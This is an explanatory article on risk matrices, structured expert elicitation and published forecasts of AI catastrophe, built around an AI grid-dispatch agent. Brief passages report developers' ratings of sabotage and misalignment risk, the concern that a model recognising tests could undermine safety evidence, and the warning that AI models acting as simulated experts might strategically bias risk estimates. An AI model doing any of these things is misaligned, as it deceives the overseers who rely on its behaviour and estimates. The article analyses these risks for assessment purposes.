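Some organisations number the severity and likelihood levels in their matrix from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. A catastrophic harm in the lowest likelihood band (5 × 1) scores the same as a minor harm in the highest (1 × 5). If the operator sends every score of 10 or more to its board, moving the blackout from "below 0.2%" to "0.2 to 1%" raises its score from 5 to 10 and brings it to the board.

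This arithmetic is misleading because the numbers are only ranks. A level 5 harm may be thousands of times as bad as a level 1 harm, not five times. Suppose a minor fault costs €1 million and a national blackout costs €10 billion. A 50% chance of the fault has an expected cost of €0.5 million, and a 0.1% chance of the blackout has an expected cost of €10 million. Both score 5, although the blackout's expected cost is twenty times as high.

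Multiplying ranks also overweights the middle of the grid. Suppose each step on either scale represents a fivefold increase. The combinations 5 × 1, 3 × 3 and 1 × 5 then have about the same expected harm, but 3 × 3 scores 9 and the others score 5. Adding the ranks would give all three a 6.

The risk analyst Tony Cox wrote the best-known critique of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. One reason is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. It is worst in the lowest likelihood band, which has no lower limit above zero, so a 0.19% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance get the same entry.

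Cox also warned that a matrix can do worse than random choice when more severe hazards tend to be rarer, as catastrophes usually are. In an invented example, a matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, and rates a hazard "low" if both are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above it. The two scores add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with scores of 0.4 and 0.35 is rated "low" with a product of 0.14, while one with scores of 0.65 and 0.1 is rated "medium" with a product of 0.065. Every "medium" hazard has a smaller product than every "low" one. This matrix overstates the extreme hazards, whereas multiplying ranks understates them, so the direction of the error depends on the design.

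Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains when a risk matrix agrees with a calculation of likelihood times severity. At a minimum, every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. The lowest likelihood band runs down to zero, so each of its cells contains risks smaller than some of those with the bottom rating, and none of them can have the top rating. On a matrix that meets this condition, an assessor who picks the lowest band rules out the top rating, even for human extinction.

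*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with these matrices and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. Those methods would fix the arithmetic, but a mistaken estimate of 0.01% would do as much damage in a spreadsheet as in a risk matrix.

The risk consultant Julian Talbot defends matrices, arguing that they encourage discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself, and help people focus on the biggest risks (Talbot (2018)). He also stresses that Cox advised caution and careful explanation of the judgements behind a matrix, rather than condemning it. These are good reasons to use a matrix for floods and equipment failures. They are weaker for a catastrophe in the lowest band, because focusing on the highest ratings draws attention away from that entry, perhaps before anyone has discussed it.

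### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose the operator's engineers produce a careful argument that the five-year risk of a blackout is 0.01%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is really the probability of the harm *if the argument is sound*. The theory behind it may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. If *X* is the harm and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

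P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the harm given that the argument is sound. If the engineers' argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 4% if it is, the total is 0.01% × 0.95 + 4% × 0.05, or about 0.21%. That is just above the lowest band, and under the operator's rule it sends the blackout to the board. About 95% of the total comes from the possible flaw. If the engineers refined their estimate from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the total would still be slightly above 0.2%.

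Rechecking the arithmetic may not reveal a mistaken assumption. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react.

Ord and colleagues use as their test case the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the argument behind that figure had only a one in a billion chance of being unsound, that chance would be 10³¹ times as large as the estimate. The figure follows from the theory, so it is very little help in deciding how much confidence to have in the theory itself.

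A weakness of the formula is that P(X|not A) has no base rate either. A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is flawed, so a flaw does not necessarily mean danger. If the blackout risk were 0.1% instead of 4% when the argument fails, the total would be only about 0.015%. The result therefore depends on how likely the assessor would think the harm was without the argument. Many physicists would have started from a very low figure for a collider disaster, but much of the disagreement about an AI agent running a national grid is over that starting figure.

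### What earns a negligible rating

Some speculative harms deserve a negligible rating. If assessors could never use it, they would have to take every imaginable disaster seriously, and the likelihood field would no longer help them set priorities. In the extreme case, known as Pascal's mugging, anyone could justify almost any demand by describing a large enough disaster, because even a tiny probability of enormous harm would always require action.

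*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the *Challenger* accident to argue that a possible disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. It adds that the Shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair point about advanced AI in general, but an assessor can still safely enter "negligible" for some harms, such as the chance that a spelling checker with no connection to the grid will cause a national blackout.

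Under the formula, one way the operator could qualify for the lowest band is to make a blackout unlikely even if the engineers' argument is wrong. The agent could recommend actions while human controllers issue the instructions, and the operator could use protective equipment that the agent cannot alter. If these measures cut the risk of a blackout under a flawed argument from 4% to 0.5%, the total risk would fall from 0.21% to about 0.03%.

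A second argument that does not depend on the first would also help. If each has a 5% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both are flawed, and the total is about 0.02%. But if the same engineers built both arguments from the same data, the second might be flawed in half the cases where the first is. The total would then be about 0.11%, which is still in the lowest band but closer to its upper limit.

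A very long and relevant record can also justify entering "negligible". Cosmic rays have been producing collisions at least as energetic as the collider's for billions of years, and dense stars that should have trapped any dangerous black holes these collisions produced still exist. Because astronomers can observe many such stars, this evidence does not depend on the Earth having survived.

For AI, the most practical evidence is often that a system cannot do what the harm requires. Showing this requires tests with a wide safety margin, which the assessor has to repeat when the model, its tools or its access changes. The operator could reasonably rate the blackout risk as negligible while the agent only writes reports, but would need a new argument once the agent gains control of a power station.

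### "Very low" in developers' risk reports

Anthropic has published a series of reports that rate catastrophic risks in words. It defines these as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) began the series, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* followed in February 2026. Anthropic rated a new model, Mythos Preview, in April, and the August 2026 edition of the *Risk Report* covered models in use up to mid-July.

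| Date | Risk | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions by deployed models | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |
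| April 2026 | Misalignment, Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

The February summary gives no percentages, so a reader cannot tell whether "very low" means a lower risk than "very low but not negligible" or the same risk. On Staffordshire's labels, "very low" covers any probability below 0.2% over five years, but even a 0.1% chance of human extinction would be an expected loss of about eight million lives. The labels are also easy to mix up. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected a report summary that had described the alignment risk of two newer models as "low", when the main text described it as "very low".

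The August report defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Its risk levels, such as "low", therefore combine how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much of it the safeguards would stop.

The August report rates severe misalignment that is widespread but undetected as "very unlikely", based on two claims that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion only if they do not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine more than one of the four claims. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about an earlier report, although it agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible".

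Anthropic's reason for moving to "low" in August was similar to that of Ord and colleagues. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher level because recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. It repeated this explanation when it released Claude Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz agreed with the change and added that the total risk could not be below "low" because the report already gave that rating to one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment.

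Other developers are harder to compare. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* credits Meta with combining its evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of a model, and rates Meta's report notably better in this respect than OpenAI's or xAI's.

A rating can also be right when the argument for it is poor. In its May review, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not establish this. The staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that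 the model could not do the research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

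## How is a probability obtained from experts?

Anthropic's risk ratings and METR's reviews of them both depend on the judgement of people who know the systems, and the grid operator could use expert judgement too. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes options ranging from asking one person for a best guess to following a formal, documented procedure for obtaining and combining probabilities. Only the formal procedure counts as expert elicitation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first tried to standardise it in 1975 and found that experts differed widely. Much of the later work is about how to handle those differences.

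### The steps of an elicitation

The operator first writes a question that the facts could later settle. A common test is whether a person who can see the future, but does not know what the operator had in mind, could answer the question without asking what counts as a national blackout. The operator's definition mostly passes, because everyone will know whether the whole network lost supply within five years. Whether human controllers would have prevented the blackout is harder to settle, so the question should also name the body whose investigation will decide.

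The panel needs people who know power systems and people who know how AI agents fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 specialists considered people with both kinds of knowledge necessary for meaningful estimates but very scarce. The experts should also declare conflicts of interest, since the engineers who know the dispatch agent best probably work for its supplier.

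Many experts have little experience stating probabilities, so a facilitator trains them on practice questions and tells them how they did. The facilitator then asks each expert privately for the lowest and highest plausible values, and then for a best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it and give ranges that are too narrow.

Very small probabilities are especially hard to elicit. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that experts may give 0% as the lower end of their range, and suggest that thinking in frequencies sometimes helps. The operator could ask how many of 10,000 grids would have a blackout if this agent ran each for five years. An expert might answer between 2 and 500, with a best guess of 50, which is 0.5%.

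In most protocols, the experts then see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Finally, an analyst combines the answers and records the reasons behind them.

### Four protocols

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts send in estimates with written reasons, without needing to meet. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates until they stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to disagree with a famous professor. But agreement at the end may come from pressure to conform, and the method is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts the usual time for three rounds at three to four months.

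In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group, and then make a second set of private estimates, which the analyst combines. The experts do not have to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to study how AI might help cyber attackers. Each expert gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, and said how confident they were that the true value lay within the range. Experienced forecasters joined the discussions to question the specialists' reasoning. One risk model could take up to a month of part-time work from each expert.

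Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having falsified three of them and the reasons supporting them. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one expert, but other assessors could easily repeat it.

In the Sheffield framework, experts write down their judgements privately and then meet to agree on a single probability distribution. The facilitator asks them what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so nobody has to give up a personal opinion. The discussion can expose weak arguments, but a forceful speaker may influence the result too much.

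The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, in which experts do not need to reach agreement. The analyst weights each expert's answers by how well that expert does on seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the experts do not know, but the analyst knows or will soon learn. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, the seed questions were about past changes in food prices. The experts who did best on them had the most influence on the estimates of prices after Brexit.

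### How Cooke's scores work

For each quantity, an expert usually gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three numbers create four intervals, which should contain the true answer with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst finds the share *s* of true answers that fell into each interval and calculates

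D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where *N* is the number of seed questions. *D* is zero if the shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large through bad luck. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

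The information score rewards narrow ranges. The analyst sets a background range wide enough to include everyone's answers, and works out the share *r* of that range that each of the expert's intervals covers. If the analyst treats all values in the background range as equally likely, the score for one question is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

and the expert's information score is the average over all questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. Experts with a calibration score below a cut-off get no weight.

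Suppose engineers A and B answer ten seed questions, each with a background range of 0 to 100. Both always give a median of 50, but B gives narrower ranges.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Range on each question | 30 to 70 | 40 to 60 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Weight, before any cut-off | 99.5% | 0.5% |

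B's 90% ranges missed six of the ten answers, when they should have missed about one. Being twice as informative cannot make up for that. Cooke designed the scores so that nobody could earn a high weight by being precise but wrong.

Experts usually answer ten seed questions. Cooke (2022) acknowledges in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that ten are enough to reveal only large differences between experts. The calibration score also treats the questions as independent, so an expert's score may be worse than it should be if one misunderstanding about power grids could spoil five answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

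### Does weighting by performance help?

In an early comparison of 45 studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the analysts set the weights and tested them on the same seed questions. They also judged the results by Cooke's own scores.

A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and tests them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, setting the weights with 80% of each study's questions and repeating the test for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed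 questions, and performance weighting did better in 42.

Performance weighting did better than equal weighting because it produced narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so both methods were reasonably well calibrated.

Other researchers found a smaller advantage or none. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weighting did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later did the same with 40 studies and found no significant difference. Cooke objects that this kind of test is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight when the method is tested on that question. The objection is sound, but much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and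 co-authors, and most of it still uses Cooke's scores to compare the methods. One exception comes from another team, which found that the median from performance weighting was closer to the truth in 74% of about 75 million test predictions.

Asking for ranges helps even if the analyst weights everyone equally. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, and the average of the experts' medians was 533. When the analysts combined the experts' full distributions and took the median, they got close to 200 whether they weighted the experts equally or by performance. Across 570 such predictions, averaging the medians gave errors about 1.46 times as large as combining full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came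 from using full distributions, so an operator that cannot find good seed questions can still get much of the benefit.

### How the combining rule changes the answer

Suppose three grid experts have finished their discussion and put the five-year chance of a blackout at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, but the operator needs one number for the form.

| Rule | Result | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 5 to 25% |
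| Median | 1% | on the border between "0.2 to 1%" and "1 to 5%" |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 1 to 5% |

Taking the mean amounts to assuming that one of the three experts is right and that each is equally likely to be right. Almost 95% of the mean comes from the expert who said 20%. Taking the mean is reasonable if that expert may have noticed a flaw the others missed, but it also lets one alarmist determine the entry.

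Using the median means assuming that the middle estimate is the best guide and that it doesn't matter how far away the others are. A median of 1% would be the same whether the highest estimate was 2% or 90%.

To take the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. Here the odds are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25, and the cube root of their product is 0.0136, which is a probability of 1.3%. This rule assumes that experts' opinions should count equally on a scale of ratios, so that a factor of ten downwards matters as much as a factor of ten upwards. Its supporters like it because, if all the experts learn the same new evidence and update correctly, the analyst can combine their opinions before or after the update and get the same result. Its weakness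 is that one extremely low estimate can pull the result down a long way. If the first expert said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the result would drop to 0.14%, which is in the lowest band, while the mean would stay at 7.0%.

Performance weights can greatly raise or lower the mean. The weighted mean is 16% if the expert who said 20% gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each, but 2.2% if the expert who said 0.1% gets the 80%.

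Averaging the end points of experts' ranges can produce a range that none of them believes. Cooke and colleagues give an example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1, another's is 10 to 11, and the averaged range is 5 to 6. Combining the experts' full distributions instead keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

Since the rule for combining estimates can decide the band, the operator should choose it before anyone sees the estimates, and should publish the individual answers with the result. The operator should also find out why the experts disagree, which can matter as much as the choice of rule. If the expert who said 20% had mistakenly included attacks by intruders, which the operator records separately, and revised the estimate to 4% after excluding them, the mean would fall from 7.0% to 1.7%.

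### Nuclear accidents and earthquakes

The nuclear industry has used elicitation for accidents that have rarely or never happened. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of five American plants, for which several hundred experts had estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. The experts judged narrow questions, such as how a containment building would behave under extreme pressure, rather than the overall chance of a catastrophe, and analysts fed their answers into a model of the plant.

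In the 1990s, the Commission and the European Union used Cooke's method to study the consequences of a reactor accident. In the 2021 interview *Building on Foundations*, Cooke traces the EU's guide to elicitation procedures to this work. One panel estimated how radioactive material would spread through the air and answered 23 seed questions. Scientists can answer questions on this subject without a past accident by releasing a harmless tracer and measuring where it goes.

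Seismologists developed a different procedure after two large studies in the 1980s gave very different estimates of the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which American nuclear and energy bodies had set up, concluded that many of the problems with such studies were procedural rather than technical. It defined four levels of study, with more experts and more review at each higher level.

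In the most thorough studies, some experts present data and argue for particular theories at a series of workshops. Other experts, called evaluators, question these experts and give each theory a weight. The evaluators are supposed to represent the full range of views that well-informed specialists could defend, instead of promoting their own. Independent reviewers follow the work from the beginning, so they can object before the result is final.

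Ten experts used a similar approach to estimate the chance that a volcano would break through the nuclear waste repository the US government planned to build at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They had no past cases to count, but they could study where and when volcanoes had formed nearby over millions of years. Their combined estimate was between 1 and 2 in 100 million a year.

### What seed questions cannot test

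The grid operator could write good seed questions about its agent, such as how many instructions the human controllers will want to overrule in next month's trial, or what share of unseen simulated faults the agent will handle correctly. The answers would arrive within weeks. According to Hanea and Nane, the most desirable seed questions ask for predictions in the same field.

Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real one. But an expert could be excellent at predicting ordinary errors and poor at judging a blackout, which might require several rare faults at once. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be poor at estimating how strongly different quantities depended on each other, and vice versa.

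The scores are also weak evidence of how well an expert judges extreme probabilities. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth nine times out of ten has shown good judgement about values between the 5th and 95th percentiles, but this does not show whether the expert's estimate of 0.1% should have been 0.01%. Cooke notes that expert judgement constrains the tails of a distribution poorly and chose an information score that is insensitive to them.

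Colson and Cooke describe the ideal subject for elicitation as something scientists could measure in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. Toxicologists have related measurements from other animals. Colson and Cooke also warn that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. The behaviour of an AI agent may be just as hard to predict, especially if its supplier keeps changing the model.

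Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, including the experts who answer surveys or enter forecasting tournaments about them. Jackson and colleagues observe that only the events a model of such risks is supposed to help prevent could fully validate it. An elicitation can still reveal what the experts disagree about, and the operator may be able to test some of those points.

### Language models as simulated experts

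Because human panels are slow and expensive, several teams have tried replacing the experts with language models. Lorenz and Fritz ran the Delphi method with five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. One language model played all five experts and the facilitator.

Lorenz and Fritz first asked the panels to predict how often various AI agents would succeed on three hacking benchmarks, using the results of other agents. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The predictions became much worse when they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the models were evidently using what they knew about the agents.

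They then compared the simulated panels with human ones. In a study of how much AI would help someone develop malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 points on average, while the study's two human panels differed from each other by almost 17 points. The models matched the experts less closely on longer-term forecasts. Both models gave a median of about 65 mm for the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts' median was 120 mm.

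*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports a similar comparison for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But the simulated experts' risk estimates did not always rise as the attacker's AI became more capable, while the human experts' estimates rose steadily.

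Agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence that they are right. In both studies, they disagreed less than humans did. In the ransomware part of the tests by Lorenz and Fritz, a round of feedback reduced the average difference between roles played by the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, while the difference between the two models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. Five roles played by one model therefore do not provide five independent opinions, and an operator would learn more by using several models.

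Seed questions can also help when the experts are language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weighting to groups of models and found that it was most useful when some of them were unreliable. This does not solve the problem for catastrophes, because models have no more of a track record on them than people do. The hacking benchmarks cover success rates that researchers can measure in a few dozen or a few hundred attempts, which are very different from a 0.1% chance of a blackout.

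Simulated panels are more clearly useful for finding badly worded questions. On one ransomware question, most of the simulated experts confused the average ransom among victims who paid with the average across all successful attacks. Lorenz and Fritz noticed the mistake in the models' written reasoning and reworded the question. This removed most of the gap between the simulated and human answers. The grid operator could test its own questions this way before putting them to human experts.

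Using the models' numbers as the final estimate is riskier. Jackson and colleagues warn that the estimates are circular when an AI system judges the danger from AI systems like itself, and that more capable models might bias their answers strategically. If the dispatch agent and the simulated experts ran on the same model, a blind spot in that model could cause the blackout and also lead the simulated experts to overlook it.

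## What probabilities have experts given, and can policy rest on them?

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how much harm they expected from AI by 2030. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. In a forecasting tournament three years earlier, AI experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and generalist forecasters with good track records had put it at 0.01%. On the UK scale, 21.5% falls in the second-highest band, 0.35% in the second-lowest and 0.01% in the lowest. An assessor who wants to use a published likelihood needs to know why these estimates differ so much.

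### The 2026 Delphi study

To qualify for the study, an expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The participants came from 37 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, and only nine worked at leading AI companies. They rated a risk only if they considered themselves knowledgeable about it, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The study used the Delphi method, with rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed every round.

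For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech has published online, covers ten kinds of harm. A catastrophe means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were told to use the highest level.

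They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average chance of a catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
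| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The range of individual opinions was much wider.

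Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation. They did not ask for a combined probability, and catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

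The researchers describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. But they also call for urgent action, and argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That argument depends on the percentages being at least roughly right.

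### The tournament and its successors

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people who have predicted events unusually well, mostly in politics and economics over short periods. The participants worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. Hadshar's summary, written with the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. The tournament defined a catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

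| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Individual answers varied far more than the medians. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people.

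Forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored for decades, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will say. Those who did this best gave lower risk estimates, which would be a reason to favour the low figures if the skill carries over to predicting events. But the superforecasters did better mainly because they predicted one another well, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

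In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's view. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

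By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had greatly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual result an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which machine learning researchers improved their forecasts by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

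Overall, though, the two groups in the tournament were almost equally accurate, partly because participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple assumption that nothing would change. People's accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with how high they put the long-term risks.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress do not necessarily underestimate the risk of catastrophe. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. Faster progress should therefore raise their estimates several-fold, but they would still be lower than those of the most worried experts.

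The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month or so through a project called LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%.

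The same survey covered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought it would most likely come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The grid operator's blackout is an example of the second.

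### Where the gap comes from

The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is one million, and the tournament's is about 800 million. How much this matters depends on how quickly catastrophes become rarer as they get bigger. The higher threshold lowers the probability by a factor of about 24 if every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event three times rarer, and by a factor of 800 if it makes an event ten times rarer. The Delphi experts' 21.5% is about 60 times the tournament experts' 0.35%, which is between those two factors, so the different thresholds could explain the whole gap.

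But thresholds do not explain why the Delphi figures are higher than LEAP's forecasts of the smaller disaster. Any single AI-driven event that meets the Delphi study's threshold for deaths or money also meets LEAP's, so LEAP's probability should be higher. LEAP's experts thought that the smaller disaster, if it happens, has a one in four chance of coming by 2031, which combined with the 62% makes about 16%. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a catastrophe from just one of their 24 risks.

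Part of the reason may be that the Delphi scale counts more kinds of events as catastrophic, including the loss of power in several countries. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal killed far fewer than a million people, but it might have qualified if an AI system had caused it. A blackout in one country would normally be only "severe" on this scale, although the UK register lists it as catastrophic.

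Some experts may also have added up losses over the five years instead of imagining one event. The question asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk between 2025 and 2030. One participant, writing about discrimination by AI systems, doubted that mitigations could keep the damage below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that is $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe on the form, so losses of this kind could meet the threshold even if no one noticed a catastrophe.

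The time horizon does not explain the gap. The tournament's forecasts for 2030 covered about eight years and the Delphi study's covered five, so the tournament's should have been higher, all else equal. News since the tournament also seems to explain little of the gap. The tournament's participants finished forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its experts' figure of 0.35% lies between those that LEAP's experts gave in 2026 for slow and rapid progress.

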